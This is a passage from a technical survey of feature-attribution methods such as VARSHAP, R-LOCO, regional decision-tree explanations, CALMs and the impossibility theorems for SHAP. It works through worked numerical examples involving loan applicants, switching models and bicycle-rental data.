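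Similar reference data aren't always what the user needs. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) explains unusual energy use by choosing reference data that closely resemble the anomaly. If those data were themselves anomalous, the attributions would, by completeness, sum to a small total and wouldn't explain why the model raised an alarm. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also chooses the reference separately for each instance, but it uses counterfactual points, which are closer to what a rejected applicant wants.

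The loan applicant without savings shows the limits of comparing people with their neighbours. Suppose similar applicants have an average card debt of $2,500 and none has $10,000 in savings. Savings then gets zero instead of −10, so he would no longer conclude from the attributions that he should save a little more. But his card debt of $2,200 gets +1.5 because he owes less than his neighbours, and he can't learn from the attributions that paying off $200 would get him the loan.

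### VARSHAP

Gajewski and colleagues go further from ordinary SHAP. Their method, VARSHAP, draws the unknown features independently from a Gaussian centred on the instance. The Gaussian's variance for each feature is a constant $\alpha$ times that feature's variance in the training data, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a smaller neighbourhood.

Centring the reference on the instance would ruin an attribution based on average outputs, because the slope term vanishes. Every feature of a linear model would get exactly zero. VARSHAP avoids this by using the variance of the output as the value function:

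$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, X^*_{\bar S})\big]$$

When every feature is known, the output can't vary, so $v$ is zero. The attributions therefore sum to the negative of the output's variance when no feature is known, and each feature's attribution is the average change in variance when its value becomes known.

For a linear model, fixing feature $j$ removes its own contribution to the variance, so

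$$\phi_j = -w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X^*_j)$$

This does not depend on how far the instance is from the mean. If a year of age adds half a point of risk and the perturbations have a standard deviation of two years, age gets $-0.25 \times 4 = -1$ for both a 52-year-old and a 90-year-old. VARSHAP also does well on the switching model. With a standard deviation of 0.1 at the instance in the table above, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each get −0.01 and every other feature gets practically zero.

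However, the attributions no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The minus sign means only that knowing the feature reduces the variance, and an appendix to the paper uses the opposite convention, which makes the same numbers positive. Coefficients of 5 and −5 give the same result. In the curved model, the instances at 1 and 3 get identical values again, since the slopes there are 1 and −1. The applicant without savings would learn that card debt matters, but not whether to pay it off or borrow more. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so doubling a slope quadruples the attribution.

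### Why variance

Gajewski and colleagues justify variance with a uniqueness proof. They first ask that adding a constant to every output should leave the attributions unchanged. They take this to mean that the value function should average some continuous function $d$ of the output's deviation from its local mean. They then impose three conditions:

1. A deviation of zero counts for nothing, so $d(0) = 0$.
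2. Positive and negative deviations count equally, so $d(-z) = d(z)$.
3. If the total deviation is the sum of two independent deviations, the average of $d$ for the total is the sum of the averages for the parts.

To see why these lead to the square, let one deviation be $s$ or $-s$ with equal chance, and let the other be $t$ or $-t$. The third condition then requires

$$\tfrac12\big[d(s+t) + d(s-t)\big] = d(s) + d(t)$$

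Setting $s = t$ gives $d(2t) = 4d(t)$. Repeating the argument gives $d(kt) = k^2 d(t)$ for every whole number $k$. The same formula then holds for fractions and, by continuity, for all numbers. With the scale fixed by $d(1) = 1$, the only solution is $d(z) = z^2$, which makes the value function the variance. The absolute value fails because with $s = t = 1$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

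The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that local attributions have to use variance. Adding a constant already leaves ordinary Shapley values unchanged, because the constant cancels in every difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The second condition assumes that direction doesn't matter, and anyone who wants to know whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction will reject it.

Dividing variance among inputs is an older idea. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites work from 2014 that used Shapley values to allocate a model's overall variance to its features. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), Fel, Cadene and colleagues used a related division of variance to explain a neural network's predictions for images.

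Amoukou and Brunel note that the global version can be interpreted as percentages of the output's variance, whereas ordinary local Shapley values are harder to interpret and can cancel. VARSHAP values can't always be read as percentages either, because fixing a feature at the instance's value can increase the variance. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ when $x_6$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and the instance has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_6 = -0.05$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of the draws have a non-negative $x_6$, so the output is 0. Fixing $x_6$ at −0.05 excludes those draws and raises the variance from 0.0069 to 0.01. The attributions are −0.0085 for $x_1$ and +0.0015 for $x_6$.

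### The patient-group experiments

Gajewski and colleagues tested whether attributions change when the model changes only far from the instance. They simulated three groups of patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. In the first dataset, the outcome for everyone was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, they changed the formula to $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ for group C only. They then explained the prediction for a patient at $(0, 0)$, the centre of group A.

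In the first dataset, SHAP gave both features positive values, the larger to $X_1$. In the second, the value of $X_1$ increased and that of $X_2$ became negative. The VARSHAP and LIME attributions changed less. The results were similar for neural networks trained on the data and for models that applied the formulas exactly, so training errors can't explain the change in the SHAP values.

The experiment clearly shows that SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from the patient being explained. Gajewski and colleagues call this an "inherent flaw", but someone who wants a contrast with the population would expect the attributions to change. In the first dataset, the attributions for a patient at $(0, 0)$ are $-\mu_1$ and $-0.2\mu_2$, so they come entirely from where the other patients are. Changing the predictions for 5,000 of those patients changes the comparison, even though this patient's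 prediction stays the same.

Their second experiment used the outcome $|X_1 + X_2|$ and added a feature $X_3$ that had no effect. Near the kink, where $X_1 + X_2 = 0$, LIME gave $X_3$ a substantial share of the attribution, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none. They blame LIME's assumption of linearity. Sampling noise seems a more likely cause, because Garreau and von Luxburg proved that without such noise LIME gives unused features zero attribution. A linear fit centred on the kink has slopes near zero for $X_1$ and $X_2$, so even a little noise in the slope for $X_3$ would be large by comparison.

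Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that independent Gaussian perturbations are a simplification, particularly for correlated features such as a patient's height and weight, which would vary separately. Yes/no features are also a problem, since a Gaussian around "no bankruptcy" produces applicants with values such as 0.3 bankruptcies, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Neighbourhood SHAP avoids fractional values because it takes every value from a real data point, but it can only make comparisons where there are data points nearby.

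## The view that regions of similar behaviour should be explained

A model can use different formulas for two nearby data points and the same formula for two distant ones, so a neighbourhood defined by distance may include points on which the model behaves differently. Some researchers instead look directly for groups of points on which the model behaves similarly, and explain each group as a whole.

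One argument for this view is that averages over a whole dataset hide differences. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, show that in a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour has a different effect on working days than on days off, and the average curve represents neither well. They also simulate an outcome of $3X_1 + X_3$ when $X_3$ is positive and $-3X_1 + X_3$ otherwise. The average effect of $X_1$ is almost flat, although its slope is 3 or −3 for every data point.

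Explanations of single points avoid this averaging but can be unstable, as LIME's are. A regional explanation gains stability by averaging over many points, but only those where the model behaves similarly.

### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel presented their regional method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It builds on leave-out-covariates importance, or LOCO, which measures how much worse one can predict an output without a given feature. Let $f_0$ be the best predictor that uses all the features and $f_{-j}$ the best one that does without feature $j$. With squared error, leaving out feature $j$ for a data point $x$ with output $y$ costs

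$$\Delta_j(x, y) = \big(y - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 - \big(y - f_0(x)\big)^2$$

LOCO averages this loss over the whole dataset, so it gives everyone the same numbers. R-LOCO averages it over groups:

1. Train one predictor on all the features, and another for each feature left out.
2. For every data point, list the loss for each feature.
3. Cluster the data points so that those with similar lists go together.
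4. Assign a new instance to the cluster whose members are closest to it in input space.
5. Report that cluster's average losses as the instance's attributions.

To explain a model, R-LOCO uses the model's own predictions as $y$. It never has to query the model, so an auditor who has only a table of inputs and predictions can still use it. However, the predictors in its first step only approximate the model. Amoukou and Brunel train them with XGBoost, which builds collections of decision trees, and if the approximation is poor, the losses will be wrong.

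R-LOCO does most of its computation before it explains any instances. On a dataset of Californian house prices, it took 33.5 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to explain the test instances, while SHAP took about 21 seconds in total and LIME about 35.

The switching model outputs $X_1 + X_2$ when $X_6$ is negative and $X_3 + X_4$ when it is positive. If the predictors are exact, the loss $\Delta_j$ is the squared difference between the prediction and the average output when only feature $j$ is unknown. When $X_6$ is negative, this loss is $x_1^2$ for $X_1$, zero for $X_3$, and a quarter of $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)^2$ for $X_6$.

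| Feature | Loss at $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$ | Average loss where $x_6 < 0$ | Average loss over all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If R-LOCO's cluster is exactly the negative side, R-LOCO gives the values in the middle column. $X_3$ and $X_4$ get zero, as they should on this view.

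$X_3$ and $X_4$ get zero credit because LOCO leaves out one feature at a time and keeps the rest known, including $X_6$. Their Shapley credit came entirely from coalitions that leave $X_6$ unknown. The clustering does not cause the zeros, since the instance's own losses for $X_3$ and $X_4$ are also zero.

Clustering helps instead with $X_1$, whose loss for this instance is tiny only because $x_1$ is close to its mean. Within a region where the model is linear and the features are independent, the average loss for feature $j$ is its squared coefficient times its variance, however far the instance is from the mean.

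That advantage fades as the clusters get smaller, because the averages then approach each instance's own losses, which grow with the square of the distance from the mean. The earlier lender's score is additive, so the same formula applies to every applicant. But leaving out bankruptcy gives a loss of $38^2 = 1{,}444$ for an applicant who has one and $2^2 = 4$ for one who doesn't. Clustering by losses would probably separate these two groups, although the model doesn't behave differently for them. These losses still measure each applicant's contrast with the population, but squaring removes its sign.

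Like VARSHAP values, these losses don't show an applicant which way to change a feature. They also don't add up to the prediction or to its difference from an average. Every member of a cluster gets the same attributions, so two people with very different savings could receive identical explanations.

### When a cluster stays inside one region

Theorem 4.1 in Amoukou and Brunel's paper concerns models that are linear within each of several boxes, as in their Theorem 2.1. If R-LOCO's cluster lies entirely inside the box that contains the instance, the attributions depend only on the formula in that box.

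Every point in the cluster gets its prediction from the local formula. Leaving out a feature that doesn't define any border can't move a point into another box, so the average output without that feature also comes from the local formula. Both parts of the loss are therefore local.

The argument fails for features that define borders, though the theorem's wording includes them. In the switching model, the loss for $X_6$ contains $x_3$ and $x_4$, which only the other formula uses. If that formula were $10X_3 + 10X_4$, the average loss for $X_6$ on the negative side would rise from 0.33 to 16.8, even with perfect clusters. This increase is reasonable for a feature that decides which formula applies, but it isn't local.

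Real clusters will often mix regions. Amoukou and Brunel show that the resulting error is proportional to the share of misplaced points. If 10% of a cluster's points come from the positive side of the switch, $X_3$ gets 0.03 and $X_1$ gets 0.30, so the ranking doesn't change. But the error also depends on how steep the model is in the other region. If the coefficients on the positive side were 10, the same 10% would give $X_3$ a loss of 3.3, eleven times that of $X_1$.

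### Finding the clusters

One could cluster the inputs instead of the losses. Amoukou and Brunel argue against this, using K-means as their example, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. They conclude that the features other than $X_6$ act as noise, because the centres differ only in $X_6$ if they are the averages of the two true regions. But a border that depends only on the sign of $X_6$ is exactly right for this model.

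The main difficulty is finding those centres. The inputs fill a six-dimensional cube evenly, so halving the cube along $X_5$ improves the K-means objective just as much as halving it along $X_6$. The losses, however, contain information about the switch, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ have positive losses on one side and $X_3$ and $X_4$ have them on the other.

The paper's experiment supports this explanation. It used a small decision tree to describe each set of clusters. The tree split first on $X_6$ at zero for the clusters based on losses, and first on $X_5$, which the model never uses, for the clusters based on inputs. The losses also varied less within the loss-based clusters, with an average variance of 0.002 compared with 0.012 within the input-based clusters.

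Clustering by losses can also miss differences in a model's behaviour. In the model $X_2 \cdot \text{sign}(X_1)$, the slope of $X_2$ is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of $X_1$. If both features are symmetric around zero, the best guess of the output when either feature is missing is zero, so both losses equal $X_2^2$ whatever the sign of $X_1$. Amoukou and Brunel give this example and propose adding the signed differences $f(x) - f_{-j}(x)$ to each point's list. In this model both differences equal the output, which is $-X_2$ when $X_1$ is negative and $X_2$ when it is positive.

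This remedy doesn't work for their example. A point with $X_1$ negative and $X_2 = 0.5$ has an output of −0.5, and so does a point with $X_1$ positive and $X_2 = -0.5$. Both points get the same list of 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 and −0.5. The enriched lists separate points by the sign of the output, not by region. Dividing the signed difference for $X_2$ by $x_2$ would work, because it gives −1 where $X_1$ is negative and 1 where it is positive. The reported losses are the same in both regions, so the failure matters mainly to someone who wants to know the regions or the direction of an effect.

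A more practical problem is that the rule for assigning new instances, as printed, favours small clusters. It adds up the distances from the instance to all members of each cluster, instead of averaging them, and picks the cluster with the smallest sum. None of the appendices corrects this.

Suppose 600 data points lie on the negative side of the switch and 400 on the positive side, evenly spread within each. Measured feature by feature, the instance in the table is on average 3.76 from the negative points and 4.51 from the positive ones. The summed distances are about 2,256 and 1,804, so the rule assigns the instance to the wrong side. The rule would assign every instance in this dataset to the smaller cluster. Using average distances instead of sums fixes this case. When the aim is to explain a model's own predictions, one could also compute the new instance's losses and compare those with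 the clusters, which avoids using distances in input space.

### Why methods agree in a region without interactions

Attribution methods often contradict each other. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) trace the contradictions among three popular methods to interactions between features. Partial dependence includes only a feature's main effect. A marginal Shapley value adds an equal share of each interaction, and permutation importance, in the form they use, adds each interaction in full.

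In terms of coalitions, partial dependence is the change in the average output when the feature is revealed first. Permutation importance for a single instance is the change when the feature is revealed last, and the Shapley value averages this change over all orders. If the model is additive, revealing a feature changes the output by the same amount in every order, so all three methods agree.

A model with interactions may still be additive within a region. Laberge and colleagues therefore draw the unknown features only from data in the instance's own region. The table shows this for the switching model at $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$.

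| Feature | Revealed first | Shapley value | Revealed last | All three, with references where $x_6 < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |

Inside the region, the attribution of $X_1$ is its slope times its distance from the regional mean. Completeness also holds, since 0.2 is the prediction minus the region's average of zero. This is the same fix as comparing a salaried loan applicant only with other salaried people, except that an algorithm finds the groups. The switch gets an attribution of zero, so a reader has to learn about it from the description of the region.

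The guarantee requires that combining features from different members of a region gives a point where the model is still additive. A box such as "$x_6$ is negative" meets this requirement, but an irregularly shaped cluster may not, so computing Shapley values inside R-LOCO's clusters doesn't guarantee agreement.

Methods can also agree on an attribution that doesn't describe the effect of a small change. The earlier curved model has no interactions because it has only one feature, so all three methods give +2 at $x = 3$, although the slope there is −1. Splitting the data to remove interactions wouldn't change this.

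### Trees that search for such regions

Laberge and colleagues find regions with a decision tree. At each step, they choose the feature and threshold that most reduce either the disagreement between methods or the error of an additive approximation to the model. On a toy model that switches formulas at $x_1 = 0$, the tree split at 0.02.

They tested the trees on 60 models trained on six datasets. Attributions shrink when the reference data resemble the instance, and smaller attributions differ less, so a fair test has to account for shrinkage. Even random trees reduced disagreement for this reason. The authors also tried an ordinary regression tree, which groups instances with similar predictions. It shrank the attributions most, but their own trees reduced disagreement more, so shrinkage can't explain the whole improvement.

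In a dataset about income, every tree that Laberge and colleagues grew for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Older age then had a negative attribution for married people and a positive one for unmarried people. But each group's attributions are measured against that group's own average, so opposite signs don't by themselves prove that age has opposite effects. Laberge and colleagues also warn that attributions can jump at the border between two regions when the model's output doesn't.

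GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses curves instead of single attributions. Each curve shows the model's output for one data point as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. After centring, the curves coincide if the feature has no interactions. GADGET measures how far the curves spread around their average and splits the data where this reduces the spread most.

For a neural network trained on the simulated outcome with slopes of 3 and −3, GADGET correctly split at $X_3 \approx 0$. This outcome has the same structure as the one on which R-LOCO fails. GADGET succeeds because a rising curve differs from a falling one even when their squared losses are identical.

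Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits remove the spread entirely if GADGET is allowed to split on every interacting feature, but this can take a very large number of splits. In the model $x_1 \cdot x_2$, for example, the slope of $x_1$ is $x_2$. If $x_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the slope has a variance of 1/3 over the whole range, 1/12 within each half and 1/48 within each quarter. The variance stays above zero in any region where $x_2$ varies.

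*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that helps users decide when to stop splitting the data into regions. In the 2026 version, the package keeps a split only if it lets a sum of one-feature curves reproduce at least 1% more of the model's variance. For a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals, one curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance, and two sets of splits raise this to 90.2%. Splitting the hour curve accounts for 18.7 points of the increase. Splitting the working-day curve would add 5.5 points by itself, but it adds nothing after the hour split, which already captures the same interaction.

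Errors can be large for individual data points even when the overall figure is high. After the split for the hour feature, the hour's effect at a single data point still typically differs from its region's curve by 55 rentals, down from 96 before the split. The regional curve therefore only approximates the effect for a particular hour and day.

### GRANITE

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) show that several earlier tree and clustering methods are special cases of one procedure, which takes two explanations and splits the data until they agree. If the explanations differ in how they treat interactions, their disagreement is a weighted sum of interactions. If one uses marginal averages and the other uses conditional averages, the disagreement comes only from dependence between features.

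Explaining regions separately can avoid the dispute over marginal and conditional Shapley values. In the paper's example, the model is $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1, and $X_4$ varies around the value of $X_3$, so knowing $X_4$ gives information about $X_3$. The marginal effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$. The conditional effect adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$, which is about 0.76 when $x_4 = 1$. Within a region where $X_3$ is fixed, $X_4$ gives no further information about $X_3$, so the two effects agree. Splitting on $X_2$ similarly removes the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ within each region. The effect of $X_1$ is then $3x_1$ where $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $X_2 = -1$, regardless of the order in which features are added.

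On held-out bicycle data, trees of depth three left only 3–4% of the disagreement between individual curves and their averages. They left 11–16% of the disagreement between marginal and conditional curves. These percentages are not adjusted for the shrinkage that Laberge and colleagues found with random trees, so they probably overstate the benefit of well-chosen splits.

According to the GRANITE paper, the method works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes can require many regions. One way to use fewer regions is to keep pairwise interactions and remove only those that involve three or more features. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, instead combine interacting features into groups and attribute the prediction to the groups. For the product model at $(3, 4)$, the pair would get 10, and nobody would have to decide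 whether to split it into 6 and 4. But a loan applicant might not find a joint score for income and debt very helpful.

### Building the regions into the model

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing the opaque model with one whose regions are visible. In these models, called CALMs, each feature has one or more curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which curve applies. The prediction is a constant plus the value from each feature's applicable curve. In the bicycle data, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

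Each feature has its own regions, whereas most of the trees above use the same regions for several features. Humidity doesn't interact with any other feature in the bicycle model, so it has a single curve. The split between working days and days off applies only to features whose effects differ between the two.

The main drawback is accuracy. Across 24 datasets, CALMs were more accurate than ordinary additive models on 11 and tied on 13. Compared with additive models that also include pairwise interactions, they were more accurate on one, tied on 12 and less accurate on 11. In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions correctly from a CALM's curves and 34% from the pairwise model's plots. All participants saw the two in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

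A CALM could represent the switching model exactly. At the usual instance, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would contribute 0.1 each and everything else zero, with no need to choose a reference region. But the curve for $X_6$ would be flat, even though moving $X_6$ across zero raises the prediction by 1.8 by switching the curves of the other four features. The bicycle model has a similar hidden jump. Moving the hour past 6:30 changes which temperature and year curves apply, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change shown on the hour's own curve. The plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the jump's direction.

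## Whether a Shapley value reveals how the model responds to small changes

The dotted lines in the CALM plots mark jumps that a feature's own curve doesn't show. A Shapley value comes with no such warning, yet people often use one to guess how the prediction would respond if a feature changed slightly. We have already seen this guess go wrong for the switching model and the curved model. More generally, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in January 2024) that, for a rich enough class of models, no way of making the guess from the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

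### The guess as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. The user sees an attribution and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to some radius $\delta$. They study two such tests in detail.

In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher output. In the spurious-features task, the user wants to know whether the model responds to the feature at all near the instance, such as whether an image classifier responds to a watermark.

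One of the two descriptions serves as the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when it is false. The user doesn't know which model they have, so each number is the worst case among the models that fit the relevant description. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Guessing without using the attribution always gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For example, a user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

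### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose age is the only feature, the average age is 50, and each year adds half a point of risk. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is 1 for a 52-year-old.

Adding a constant $c$ to the output for the oldest 10% of people, who are all far from 52, raises the average output by $0.1c$, so the 52-year-old's attribution changes by $-0.1c$. With $c = 20$, the attribution becomes −1, although the model hasn't changed near 52, where each year of age still adds half a point.

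The attribution can also stay the same while the local behaviour changes. If ages between 48 and 56 are evenly spread, we can flatten the model between 50 and 54, holding it at its value for a 52-year-old, and make it steeper from 48 to 50 and from 54 to 56 so that it joins up with the rest. The output is now higher just below 52 and lower just above it, and the two changes cancel in the average. We can even tilt the middle section downwards, so that risk falls by half a point per year there, and make the joins steeper still. The average and the prediction at 52 again stay the same.

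So a 52-year-old gets an attribution of 1 whether the model's output is rising, flat or falling near age 52. Anyone who sees only the 1 can't tell these models apart. If they answer "rising" with probability $p$ and "falling" otherwise, they are right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling one with probability $1 - p$.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.3 in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper extends this to any number of features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning. Linearity here requires only that, in an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference point to the instance and multiplies it by the distance between them. For any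 test based on such a method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem assumes that the reference distribution puts some probability outside the neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ (Assumption 1). It also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which neural networks with ReLU units can represent (Assumption 2).

Theorem 3.4 states that one can choose the model's behaviour near the instance independently of the instance's attributions. We can build such a model as a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity lets us treat each function separately, and completeness fixes its attribution at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. We give the function the desired shape inside the neighbourhood, then raise or lower it outside until its average gives the desired attribution. Assumption 1 ensures that changes outside the neighbourhood affect the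 average, and Assumption 2 ensures that the class contains the finished model.

Theorem 3.3 then follows by considering two models with identical attributions, one that fits the null hypothesis and one that doesn't. Any test based on the attributions rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

In the switching model, the problem came from an interaction between features, but the models in this construction are additive. So knowing that a model is additive doesn't guarantee that its Shapley values reveal how it responds to small changes. More computation doesn't help either, because the theorem applies to exact attributions.

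### The contrast with gradients

A gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient can distinguish between the two hypotheses of a test that *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) restates. The test uses the largest change in output that the feature can cause within $\delta$, divided by $\delta$. The null hypothesis is that this ratio is at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the alternative is that it exceeds $\varepsilon$.

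The reason is simple for a smooth model whose slope changes by at most $K$ per unit. The ratio then differs from the size of the slope at the instance by at most $K\delta/2$. The two hypotheses are $\varepsilon/2$ apart, so for $\delta$ below $\varepsilon/(2K)$, checking whether the slope is steeper than $3\varepsilon/4$ is enough to tell which one holds. In the age example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.4 points per year and let the slope change by at most 0.05 points per year with each year of age. The gradient then gives the right answer for any neighbourhood of less than four years.

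Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't make a marginal Shapley value a better description of the model there, because more of the data then falls outside it. But in a large neighbourhood, gradients can miss a jump such as the one at $10,000 in savings.

### How often the sign misleads

A method with no worst-case guarantee could still be right most of the time. How often an attribution has the same sign as the slope depends a lot on the class of models.

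For example, consider $f(x) = ax + bx^2$, where $a$, $b$ and the feature are independent and standard normal. The attribution is $ax + b(x^2 - 1)$ and the slope is $a + 2bx$. For an instance above the mean, the angle between $(x,\, x^2-1)$ and $(1,\, 2x)$ gives the chance that the two have opposite signs.

| Instance | Chance that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% |
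| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 6% |

Here the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the slope more reliably as the instance moves away from the mean, because the squared term dominates both. (The earlier curved model at $x = 3$, with an attribution of +2 and a slope of −1, is one of the 6%.) This does not hold for models that oscillate quickly. If $f$ is a rapid sine wave with a random starting point, the signs disagree half of the time at every distance from the mean.

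Real networks need not resemble either class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested some experimentally. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for various features. They compared these attributions with the networks' actual behaviour in the recourse and spurious-features tasks. When they plotted sensitivity against specificity, the results lay near the diagonal, which represents random guessing. Their examples include the recourse task on wine-quality data and the spurious-features task on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

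They also plotted plain accuracy, which is harder to interpret because a user can score well without looking at any attribution. If a network responds to 80% of the features tested, a user who always answers "it responds" is right 80% of the time. The tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were no more accurate than this sort of guessing.

These results show that the problem also occurs in models that weren't contrived to produce it, at least for neural networks. They don't show how often the sign of a Shapley value is misleading for collections of decision trees, whose output is flat around most instances.

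*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) reports a more favourable result, but for a much larger change. It applies SHAP to components of a language model's internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, rather than to the model's inputs. In a test on 100 sentences, attributions for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect of removing a component better than attributions averaged over many sentences did, but they were no better at ranking the active components by importance. Removing a component is close to what a Shapley value simulates, so a method could do well on this test and still fail on small changes.

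### Whether this is a fair test of SHAP

People who use Shapley values to compare an individual with a population can accept the theorem without concern. They never took an attribution of 1 for age to mean that risk rises with age at 52. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest thinking of explanations as statistics of a complicated function, each useful for some questions and not others, just as an average is useful even though it doesn't show a trend.

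Enouen and Liu go further and call gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed". They argue that a Shapley value measures the height of a function rather than its slope, and that finding the slope requires heights at several points. They therefore look at the attributions for the instance together with those for every input that differs from it in a single feature. They call this collection the SHAP trace.

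This works well for the three age models.

| Model near age 52 | Attribution at 51 | At 52 | At 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trace is harder to use when features interact. In the switching model with $x_6$ at −0.5, the attribution of $X_3$ is $0.25x_3$, so it rises steadily with $x_3$ although the prediction doesn't change. The attribution of $X_6$ falls by the same amount. Adding up all six attributions at each point corrects the error, since completeness makes their total equal to the prediction minus a constant. But this only recovers the model's outputs, which the user could have got by running the model once at each point.

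Enouen and Liu prove that, for conditional Shapley values, the trace can answer every question about a class of models only if the class is free of interactions, including those that arise from correlated features. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data and seeing whether it is as accurate as the original. On bicycle-rental data, an additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained and a neural network left 6.6%. Adding 20 groups of up to three interacting features reduced the additive model's figure to 6.2%. On forest-cover data, the additive model was 72.4% accurate and the network 80.4%. By this check, users should be wary of SHAP on both datasets.

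The check is useful for someone who plans to plot many attributions, but passing it doesn't make a single attribution more informative about slopes, because all three age models are additive and would pass.

### What one has to know about the model

The theorem does not rule out that attributions become useful once the user knows something about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, for example, dividing the attribution by the distance from the mean gives the slope. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the user has to know.

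They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. The explanation then rules out some of these models. They count it as informative if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels. This question differs from the one in the recourse task because it concerns the model's behaviour across the data, not just near the instance.

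By this standard, gradients are also uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and has bounded outputs. One can change such a model in a tiny region around the instance to give it any gradient there, without changing its output at any other data point. Gradients become informative if the user also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes.

Shapley values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the instance. A deep tree can fit any sample of points using regions so small that they avoid all such inputs, so its attributions hardly constrain its predictions on the sample. The same holds for additive models built from deep trees. Shapley values are informative for trees of limited depth if the sample is large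 enough, but this is a weak result because any reduction in complexity counts as informative.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work arguing that SHAP can mislead people about which features matter to a prediction, even when the model is infinitely differentiable. This flaw is different from wrongly predicting the effect of small changes, but it suggests that smoothness may not be enough to make Shapley values reliable by other standards either.

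A developer can add a guarantee to the explanation instead of assuming that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues call a gradient locally stable if it changes by no more than a stated amount per unit of distance within a stated radius. Suppose a developer reports that the slope for age is 0.5 points per year, and that within three years it changes by at most 0.1 per year of distance. The user knows that risk rises by at least 1.05 points over the next three years. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this guarantee are informative even where plain gradients are not.

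Guarantees also help with Shapley values, but less. In the paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues point out that, because of completeness, stable attributions imply a stable prediction. If a model has three features and each attribution varies by at most 0.1 within a neighbourhood, the prediction varies by at most 0.3. A patient would then know that small measurement errors hardly change the prediction, but not which way they would move it.

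### Whether local references escape the theorem

Gajewski and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to replace the global reference distribution with a local one. Whether this avoids the problem depends on the method and has to be inferred from the two assumptions and the definition of completeness.

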